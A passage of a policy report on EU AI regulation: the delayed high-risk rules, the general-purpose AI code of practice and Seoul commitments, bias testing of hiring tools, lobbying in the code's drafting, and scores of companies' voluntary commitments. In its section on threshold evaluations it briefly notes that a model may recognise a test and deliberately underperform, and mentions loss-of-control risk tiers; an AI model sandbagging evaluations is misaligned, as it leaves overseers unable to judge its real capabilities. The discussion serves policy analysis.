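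Legislators gave a different explanation, and there is good evidence for it. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk systems. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then one standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were unfinished. National governments were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission about their contact point for market surveillance, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business publication Yicai.

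In July 2025, the companies asked legislators to postpone both the high-risk rules and the model rules, but legislators postponed only the high-risk rules. A lack of standards does not fully explain the difference, because general-purpose models have no harmonised standard either. The European Parliament notes that the Commission has not requested one, and model providers are referred to the code of practice instead. Developers of hiring tools had no equivalent document, and legislators cited the late arrival of alternative guidance as one reason for the delay. Having a code made it easier to enforce the model rules on time, so the decision to write one for models first affected the timing of the rules as well as which risks a code addressed.

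The lobbying and the missed deadlines could both have contributed to the delay, which was hard to avoid by the summer of 2026. Parliament voted for the Omnibus on 16 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The missing standards are a reason to give companies more time, but they do not explain why a tool sold during the delay should stay exempt once the standards are ready.

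Some critics of the AI Act were disappointed for the opposite reason. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed those requirements. If that view prevails, the rules for hiring tools could become weaker before they apply.

### Checks on current uses during the delay

The earlier hypothetical test, in which the CV-ranking tool's shortlisting rate was six percentage points lower for women than for men, illustrates the possible effect of the sixteen-month postponement. If 100,000 women a year applied through such tools, about 6,000 fewer would be shortlisted each year than if the tools treated them like the men, or about 8,000 fewer over the sixteen months. The figures are invented, and the calculation optimistically assumes that the high-risk rules would have closed the whole gap as soon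 as they applied.

Until then, applicants depend mainly on discrimination and data protection law. *AI Act*, the European Commission's public introduction to the law, says existing legislation offers some protection but is "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI.

The Omnibus removed one obstacle to checking for bias. To find out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company may need to know which applicants belong to that minority, and EU law normally restricts the use of such sensitive data. Employers that use high-risk systems, and the makers and users of other AI systems and models, may now process this data to check for bias if no other data will do and they follow strict safeguards. The EU specified that this permission does not oblige any of them to check, so employers can start before December 2027 or wait.

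Legislators were stricter about sexual images. The ban in the same regulation has applied since 2 December 2026 and has no exemption for older systems, so an image generator from 2023 needs reasonable safeguards just as a new one does. A company can comply by filtering the system's output, without retraining the model.

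## What each emphasis requires companies to test and report

A company can do most of the work required by a commitment on long-term risks in its own laboratory, before anyone outside has used the model. To find present-day harms, someone has to study how the model affects people where it is used, such as in a workplace or a welfare office.

### Thresholds in the Seoul commitments

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are the simplest model for testing and reporting on long-term risks. Sixteen companies accepted them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu. The text, archived online as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks".

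A company sets out in its framework the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It assesses its models against these thresholds before release and, where appropriate, during training. It promises not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep a risk below the threshold.

The text contains no thresholds. Companies should consult their home governments "as appropriate" and may base thresholds on a model's abilities, on estimates of risk or on where people will use it. The text does not mention discrimination either, and the closest it comes is a promise to prioritize research on "societal risks". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, 11 companies have adopted frameworks like the one Anthropic introduced in 2023.

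### The EU procedure for severe risks

The drafters of the EU code turned the Seoul outline into a detailed procedure, set out in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Every signatory must assess four risks, including cyberattacks.

The developer begins by defining the danger and writing scenarios for how it could happen. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets EU and Californian rules. The framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable risk of severe harm, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic used similar figures in its draft bill. Hiring discrimination is hard to fit into this definition because it happens one applicant at a time, and OpenAI's framework covers only the four compulsory risks.

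The developer then divides the danger into measurable levels, or tiers, at least one of which its model has not reached. OpenAI's tiers for cyberattacks range from a model that helps with known methods to one that can attack well-defended systems without human help. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, illustrates a more precise threshold. A model reaches that tier when it can solve security challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours, and do so half the time.

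Testers then evaluate the model, and they need enough time, computing power and access to bring out everything it can do, including access to a version with few or no safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most risks. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

The result may still be unclear. If a model solves 23 of 50 challenges at METR's level, its 46% score is below the 50% threshold, but with so few challenges the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 60%. The code therefore requires a safety margin that allows for test errors and later improvements in the model. A cautious developer would treat this model as having reached the tier.

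When a model reaches a tier, the developer must apply safeguards. It might filter the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or limit some abilities to customers whose identity it has checked. It must also test whether determined users can get round these measures.

Finally, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, and it must improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. By release, it normally sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes what would invalidate that justification. It usually updates the report on its most capable models every six months.

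Thresholds can affect a company's decisions well before release. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, gives this as one of two reasons for the company's slowdown, which included a two-week pause in one type of training. The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the threshold alone would have led OpenAI to slow down.

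### Weak points of the threshold method

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance, which makes it harder to relax a standard just to release a finished model. However, a company can revise its framework between models if it records the changes and informs the AI Office. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, the latest being *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new wording tracked the danger better. That may well be true, but no outside body had to approve the change.

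ALLAI, a Dutch group that took part in drafting the code, argues in *GPAI Code of Practice* that no systemic risk is acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any advanced model, since no developer can reduce the risk to zero. ALLAI's stronger argument is that businesses that profit from a release should not be left to decide whether its risks are acceptable. It also wants a company that releases a model despite a systemic risk to explain how the public benefits.

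Evaluations can also miss abilities. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. It has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, though it thought they were unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's abilities. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. The code requires developers to minimise this problem, but they cannot be sure they have eliminated it.

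The method is least developed for loss of control and manipulation, two of the four compulsory risks. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and its published framework describes no tiers for manipulation, although the code requires measurable ones. The company thinks monitoring after release may work better for manipulation. Many civil society groups would also use such monitoring to look for present-day harms.

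### A bias test on a hiring tool

A bias test can start from what happened to real applicants. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the supermarket chain in the earlier example, and that its CV-ranking tool shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and their ratio is

21% ÷ 30% = 0.7

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This tool fails the rule, but the one in the earlier hypothetical test, with a ratio of exactly 0.8, would just pass, even though it shortlisted 300 men and only 240 women.

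A ratio of 0.7 shows that women did worse. If the tool gave men and women the same chance, luck would produce a gap this wide in a group this large less than once in 100,000 tests. With only 100 men and 100 women, it would do so about one time in seven. Small minorities are even harder to test. If 20 applicants belong to a minority and the tool shortlists 30% of everyone else, it passes the four-fifths rule by shortlisting five of the 20 and fails by shortlisting four.

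The ratio does not show why women did worse. Perhaps more of the men had worked in a supermarket before. Testing the tool on matched CVs with equal qualifications can show whether it causes the gap. A tool that does cause the gap may still be legal if the employer can show that the job requires what the tool measures. Passing does not prove that a tool is fair either, because it could shortlist enough women but choose the wrong ones.

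Results may also fail to carry over from one workplace to another. Suppose the tool scores every applicant, and men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, but women's scores are slightly lower on average. Only the employer's cut-off changes between the rows below.

| Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 49% | 0.81 | Passes |
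| 30% | 21% | 0.70 | Fails |
| 5% | 2.7% | 0.54 | Fails |

A software firm could truthfully report that its tool passed in a supermarket that shortlists most applicants. A law firm that shortlists very few could then use the same tool and exclude nearly half the women it should have considered. The developer of the underlying model is even less able to predict the result, because it does not know any employer's cut-off.

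Employers often know applicants' sex, but testing for bias by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive data, which the Omnibus now lets companies use. As safeguards, companies must limit access to the data and delete it in good time, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Some rights groups dislike this solution. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations warned that AI tools can re-identify people in data even after companies remove the names. They also pointed out that the permission covers systems outside the high-risk rules, which regulators supervise less closely. An independent body that held the data and gave employers only the results would reduce the conflict between privacy and bias testing, at some cost.

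### Fundamental rights impact assessments

A fundamental rights impact assessment is broader than a bias test. Before first using an AI system, an organisation works out whose rights the system could harm and what to do about it. Article 27 of the AI Act, which the data protection website RGPD reproduces in *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, specifies six elements.

A welfare office that planned to use an AI system to score claims for signs of fraud would describe how, how often and for how long it would use the system. It would identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they might suffer, such as losing benefits after a false accusation. It would then explain how staff would oversee the system and what it would do if harm occurred, including how people could complain. The office would send the results to the national market surveillance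 authority and update the assessment when circumstances changed.

Such an assessment can identify harms that a selection ratio cannot measure. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a guide for EU-funded researchers, gives the example of a companion robot in a school. The values the robot suggests to children could affect their freedom of thought and religion, even if it treated every child the same.

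However, the duty covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. The supermarket chain would not have to assess the CV-ranking tool, although a city council that used it would. The duty also depends on the delayed high-risk rules, so the council has until December 2027 to begin.

EDRi welcomed legislators' decision to keep these assessments but fears that organisations will rely on their data protection assessments instead. The law allows an organisation to refer to its data protection assessment only where that already meets the requirement. In EDRi's experience, data protection assessments tend to concentrate on security, and some harms come from automating a decision, not from processing personal data. An office could keep its claimants' records secure and still wrongly cut off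 their benefits. Relying on a data protection assessment that overlooked such harms would be a breach, but an authority would have to read the documents closely to notice.

### Monitoring, incident reports and complaints

Signatories to the EU safety chapter must monitor their models after release. The code suggests collecting users' feedback, opening anonymous reporting channels and talking regularly to the people whom a model affects. When something goes seriously wrong, the deadline for a first report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

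| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines start on the day the company learns that its model was involved. A developer would usually hear quickly about a cyberattack but might never hear about a biased hiring shortlist. Discrimination is often a pattern across thousands of decisions, so no single rejection looks like an incident. A reporting duty works for this kind of harm only if someone is already tracking outcomes across those decisions.

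The software company behind a hiring tool has a separate duty under the high-risk rules. It reports to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, normally within 15 days, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's draft guidance. The company and the developer could therefore report the same problem to different offices.

A rejected job applicant needs to know that software ranked her, and she needs a way to ask a person to look again and somewhere to appeal. None of these reports gives her another chance at the job. Under the AI Act, people can complain to a market surveillance authority and ask for an explanation of some high-risk decisions. The delayed rules will also require employers who use such software to tell applicants. The EU code has no equivalent because it governs developers who have no dealings with her.

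### How the tests compare

| | Threshold evaluation | Bias test | Rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before release, and again as the model changes | Before sale and during use | Before first use, with updates |
| Who can check it | The AI Office and outside evaluators with access | Anyone who can submit test CVs; for real outcomes, the employer or a regulator | The market surveillance authority |
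| What it needs | Skilled testers, difficult tasks and deep access to the model | Selection results and applicants' sex, ethnicity or other characteristics | Knowledge of the people affected and of how the organisation works |
| What an affected person gains | A lower risk of disaster, but no individual remedy | Fairer treatment in future, if the company acts on the result | Possibly a way to complain |

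Threshold evaluations are easier to supervise in one respect, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. The AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). That may be enough to question a handful of developers, but 38 people could not check how thousands of employers use hiring tools.

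The public sees little of the evidence from either kind of test. CSET criticised the EU code because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Employers have no general duty to publish their selection rates.

### Measures that serve both aims

Incident reporting is useful for both long-term risks and present-day harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, covers safety and rights incidents together. A shared system could collect the same basic facts about each case, such as the model, the harm and the events that led to it, but it would need investigators with different expertise, since an expert in computer security may not recognise indirect discrimination.

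Outside evaluation can also serve both aims. After release, signatories to the EU code must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they usually cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. But the access is for studying the systemic risks the company has identified, which might not include discrimination.

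Another exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. A company can skip outside evaluation of a new model for a particular risk if it foresees no materially different danger and the model scores no higher on relevant tests than a "safe reference model". A model released before the code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. ALLAI objects that similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them and where. This is especially true of discrimination, since a model no more capable than its predecessor can still do more harm once thousands of recruiters adopt it.

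Companies also need someone inside with the authority to act on bad results. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, includes a checklist for assigning four jobs: overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it and checking that the whole process works. One way to comply is to give the monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or products. That executive could watch for rights violations as well as cyberattacks, if the company included both in the job.

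Documentation for deployers may be the cheapest measure that helps with both long-term risks and present-day harms. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a standard form on which signatories to the code's transparency chapter record each model's technical details, intended uses and data. A developer could add its bias test results, which CDT Europe wanted developers to share, along with the groups it compared and the cut-offs it used. It could also list the tasks for which the model is too unreliable or too easy to misuse, so that a bank, for example, could see whether it was safe to connect the model to its payment systems.

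## Who takes part in writing the codes

The risks, thresholds and tests in the EU code came out of about nine months of drafting, from September 2024 to July 2025. Other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, as Google complained, but developers had privileged access to the drafters, which campaigners criticized.

### How a comment became a clause

The AI Act lets the AI Office invite every provider of general-purpose models to help draw up a code, and gives civil society, academics and other companies a supporting role. The office first planned to work behind closed doors but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to Laura Caroli's CSIS analysis, *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Its public consultation in the summer of 2024 drew more than 430 responses.

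The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set out the procedure. Participants joined a plenary, an online assembly with four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to identify systemic risks, how to reduce them and how companies should manage them internally. In each round, the chairs circulated a draft, participants discussed it and sent written comments, usually within two weeks, and the chairs wrote the next version.

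CDT Europe's request to delete "large-scale" from the entry on discrimination, for example, fell to the group on identifying risks. The chairs had to weigh it against the wording of the Act, hundreds of other comments and input from companies and national governments, and the second draft kept the term. The procedure included no vote, so a popular request could still fail.

This gave the chairs great influence over the code's emphasis. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk management group SaferAI, said nine experts ran the work on the safety chapter. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks, and Markus Anderljung of the research group GovAI. Experts with these interests might have put weapons and loss of control first without any company asking them to. The AI Office also influenced the starting point,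 since the working group was to base its list of risks on a proposal from the office.

Some industry advisers were unhappy with the choice of chairs for a different reason. In IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess of the law firm Wilson Sonsini called the group "academically skewed" and worried that it would neglect practical experience.

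### The 2025 investigation into access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access* on 30 April 2025. They based it on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous. The table combines their figures with the Commission's.

| Way of taking part | Who had it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
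| Plenary and working groups | Nearly 1,000 participants, including people from almost 400 organisations | Written comments and pre-submitted questions |
| Provider workshops | A little over 30 companies, 15 of them American | Direct discussion with the chairs in every drafting round |
| Civil society workshop | Non-profit groups | One meeting, after the third draft |

Corporate Europe Observatory found that, in the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of the individuals taking part but did not get one. She wrote down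 the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

Model providers attended the same meetings and also had their own workshops. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. In the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), officials promised all plenary participants high-level minutes, but the investigation's sources said they never received any.

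Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the drafters had moved discrimination to the optional risks in March 2025. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said that the organisers told the groups "there would only be minor changes possible". The European Commission announced the chairs' plan for such workshops together with the third draft, which confirms the timing.

Many of these accounts come from participants who disliked the result, and readers cannot check the anonymous ones. But the main finding, that developers had a separate and more direct channel, does not depend on these accounts, because the Commission itself had announced that channel.

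### The case for giving developers more access

Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". His account is hard to reconcile with the workshops. The Commission gave a better defence in its earlier announcements, where it explained that developers needed to discuss the code's content directly with the chairs because the code was mainly addressed to them. Developers would have to carry out the tests and knew which ones were feasible.

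In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained about participant numbers. CSIS reported that providers made up only 4% of participants at the opening plenary and industry 21%, while academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds. That leaves at most about one participant in twelve for everyone else, including civil society, so rights groups were also a small minority.

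Having more participants matters less when nobody votes. If 1,000 people shared a two-hour meeting equally, each would have about seven seconds to speak. In a workshop of the same length for 31 companies, each would have nearly four minutes. Largely for this reason, Caroli predicted in November 2024 that the most important exchanges would take place in the provider workshops.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, one of the non-profits involved, saw the arrangement as a possible compromise in which the AI Office admitted civil society, though the Act did not require it to, and gave developers direct access. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), other groups also praised the openness of the process but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier. A small charity with one employee following the process could hardly comment on every draft in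 the time allowed, even if it could attend the meetings.

### The consultants' business ties

To support the drafting, the AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which called itself "a key partner" to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

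Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising comments is sensitive because a drafter with hundreds of submissions may rely on the summary. Padova and Thess, who wanted a larger role for developers, had also warned against letting consultants screen comments and draw conclusions from them.

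In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the complaint concerned Wavestone and Intellera. The Commission's tender had barred contractors with conflicts of interest that might harm their work.

Business ties alone do not prove a breach of that rule. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said the Commission has wide discretion and such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. He thought it important to know whether the consultants had declared them. Wavestone would not describe its tasks. The investigators did not show that any consultant had altered or suppressed a comment.

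### The threat not to sign

Developers also had power that did not depend on meetings, because the Commission needed them to sign. An anonymous civil society participant told the investigators that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to concede enough to get them.

A company can threaten not to sign the code even when signing would save it money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that following the code would cost a company €10 million a year and proving compliance with the AI Act in some other way would cost €14 million. The company would save money by signing, even if the drafters added tests that cost another €3 million. But the drafters do not know these figures, so if the company says it will not sign anything costing more than €9 million, they must either remove some tests or risk losing its signature.

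The Commission had political reasons to avoid that risk. In *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025), Luca Bertuzzi, who covers AI for the news service MLex, said that officials were under pressure to show that the AI Act did not obstruct innovation, and that signatures were the best way to show it. The US government also sent the Commission a letter criticising the code. Bengio expected such pressure, and in February 2025 he spoke of efforts "to dilute or even eliminate the AI Act" (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Bengio, leading drafter of EU code of practice for AI models*).

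The Commission had some leverage of its own. Companies that refused to sign could expect closer scrutiny and would miss the lenient first year, which Bertuzzi said the Commission had first offered in private meetings with developers. Nemitz and Oueslati argued in June 2025 that the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because it could adopt the code, even a stricter version, without the companies' signatures. Legislators have since removed its power to approve a code by implementing act, so it could not do this for a later version.

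Civil society groups could not make a comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process, and the drafting went on. Another participant said that the groups that stayed made the result look legitimate, but that leaving might weaken the text.

### What the companies won

The third draft moved towards the companies' demands before they signed, as would be expected if their threat to refuse had worked. It made assessing the risk of discrimination optional and weakened several copyright duties that Google and Microsoft had criticised. Developers who used other people's datasets would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information, instead of carrying out "copyright due diligence" on the datasets.

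The last stage is harder to interpret. Nemitz and Oueslati reported that a few leading US companies saw the latest text when others could not. In July, several members of the European Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes. According to IAPP, they also alleged that late changes had reduced public transparency and weakened risk assessment. Yet one of them, Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, though providers had also "obtained important concessions".

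The companies did not get everything they wanted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology firms, still found the code too prescriptive and thought parts of the copyright chapter had got worse. Bertuzzi found that nobody was happy with the final text and that developers were the least happy.

Meta's refusal to sign shows that one company's threat to stay out has limited force, since the drafters did not change the code enough to win Meta back. The code survived because others signed it. It had 24 signatories by March 2026, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). If Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also refused, the Commission would have found it much harder to present the code as the industry's normal route to compliance.

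xAI won a concession of a different sort by signing only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi had called selective signing the last card the Commission would play, since every major developer might then reject the same chapter. The Commission accepted it from xAI, and the others signed the whole code. Their signatures do not show how many of the earlier concessions were necessary. Some of them might have signed the second draft too, to avoid the extra scrutiny.

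### The White House and G7 negotiations

Despite its faults, the EU process was far more open than the processes behind the other main codes. The White House agreed its July 2023 commitments with seven companies and published only the finished text, so outsiders cannot trace who asked for the clause that exempts existing systems. Governments wrote the G7 code. The European Commission ran a short survey on the draft principles in October 2023, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance responded, but the G7 had no equivalent of the EU's working groups.

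Companies also had more bargaining power over the White House text than over the G7 code. A company that rejected the White House text would have faced some bad publicity but no legal duty to do the same work another way. Each clause therefore had to be acceptable to firms that could easily refuse to sign, which may help explain why the promises were so limited. The G7 governments could publish their code without any company's signature, and they included more risks to rights and society, but they could not make anyone follow it.

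### Research on corporate influence

"Regulatory capture" means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, looked for signs of it in three EU texts: the AI Act, the code of practice and the 2019 ethics guidelines. They coded passages on eight themes, including whom each text makes responsible and which risks it names. They found that the code of practice leaves developers to design, monitor and report on their own safeguards under the AI Office's supervision. The 2019 guidelines gave citizens and civil society a larger role and paid more attention to social and environmental effects.

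A close reading of the finished texts can show whose view of the problem they reflect, but not who put it there. Industry experts also helped write the 2019 guidelines, which critics accused of "ethics washing", so industry participation alone cannot explain why the later code is more technical.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) has a similar limit. Its author coded six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for shared assumptions about AI, including ones that favour the industry. The coding cannot show whether senators repeat such assumptions because lobbyists persuaded them or because they already held them.

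*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, 15 of whom named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. The experts worried about weak regulation and about rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others. Rights groups allege that the EU code has this second problem. The study reports informed opinions and did not measure how often such influence succeeds.

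*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), an American study cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), used a method better suited to that question. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules with the changes that agencies then made. Only business comments influenced the final rules. Researchers could apply this method to the EU code, which went through several drafts and attracted hundreds of written comments. They would miss whatever companies said in the provider workshops, however, and agencies may follow business comments partly because those contain better technical information.

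In March 2025, after Google and Microsoft had asked for the change, the drafters made it optional for companies to assess the risk of discrimination. In July, after members of Parliament and campaigners had objected, they partly restored the code's coverage of fundamental rights. This order of events is weaker evidence of corporate power than it looks, because the same reasoning would make the July change evidence of the critics' power.

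### The AI Act Advisory Forum

Civil society groups now have a permanent channel to the Commission through the AI Act's Advisory Forum. Applications closed in September 2025. Seven months later the Commission had still not announced the members, and non-profits complained about the delay in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026), which has a permanent seat, reports that the forum finally met on 19 June 2026, with 174 members chosen from more than 700 applicants.

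The AI Act requires the Advisory Forum to have a balanced membership. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, ECNL, a non-profit law centre that coordinated the complaint, counted 36 registered non-profits among the 174, or about a fifth. That is a larger share than civil society can have had at the code's opening plenary.

Uuk reported that on 16 November 2026 the forum's members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata as co-chairs for two years, with Santos Nunes representing commercial views. Lázaro Cabrera had criticised the code's treatment of fundamental rights in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, and she can now press that case from inside an official body before the code's expected review. The forum can only advise the Commission and the AI Board. Companies that have signed the code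 have a separate Signatory Taskforce, which has met at least four times, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*.

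## What companies have done under their commitments

Signing a code has few consequences for a company until someone checks what it does afterwards. Academics, campaigners and the companies themselves have done most of the checking on the White House, Seoul and G7 commitments. Only the EU has a regulator that can require companies to answer its questions, and it began doing so in August 2026.

### Scores on the White House commitments

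The most thorough check of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which came two years after the first companies accepted them. The researchers scored the 15 companies that joined in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions. The whole team settled the rest.

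The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Three of the eight commitments bear most directly on the dispute over emphasis:

| Company | Testing models for dangers | Protecting model weights | Research on societal risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Google | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 67% | 75% |
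| Meta | 67% | 0% | 75% |
| IBM | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all 16 | 35% | 23% | 55% |

On these averages, companies did better on societal risks than on testing or security, contrary to what their critics would expect, but the points for societal risks were easier to earn. The White House commitment lists bias and discrimination first, yet the four indicators measure whether a company empowers its trust and safety team (the staff who deal with misuse of its products), advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Google could score 100% without showing any work on discrimination. Meta earned the point on children for its partnerships with two child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

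The testing score also reflects more than attention to long-term risks. Seven companies documented tests by their own staff and eight documented tests by outsiders, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered all five dangers on the White House list. That list includes both weapons and discrimination, so a company could fail to earn the point for covering all five by neglecting either one.

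The low score for protecting model weights is the hardest to interpret. The study's abstract gives the average as 17%, not 23%, because the researchers scored Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another. Either way, at least ten companies published nothing that earned a point. Some of them hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect, and others may withhold details of their defences because publishing them would help a thief.

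Companies have less excuse for secrecy under the sixth commitment, because it is the only one in which they promised to report publicly. All 16 published information about what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Far fewer reported on either kind of danger: seven discussed societal risks such as unfairness, and five published safety evaluations.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the largest developers, took the top six places, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that joined first also did better than the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. The scores don't establish that the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023.

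Companies' own claims of compliance are not a reliable substitute for outside scoring. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the commitment was to share information with governments and other companies. Salesforce counted a program that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic more usefully published a page listing what it has done under each commitment, so readers can at least look for gaps.

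### Company reports under the G7 code

Companies that follow the G7 code can report on their own practices through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a voluntary framework in which organisations describe how they find and manage risks, govern their work, label AI-generated content and support safety research. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's September 2025 analysis, drew on submissions by 20 organisations.

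The companies covered by the OECD (2025) included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as firms that sell mainly to businesses, such as Salesforce, Fujitsu and the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. Many described increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating risks, including adversarial testing and using AI tools to study how a model behaves.

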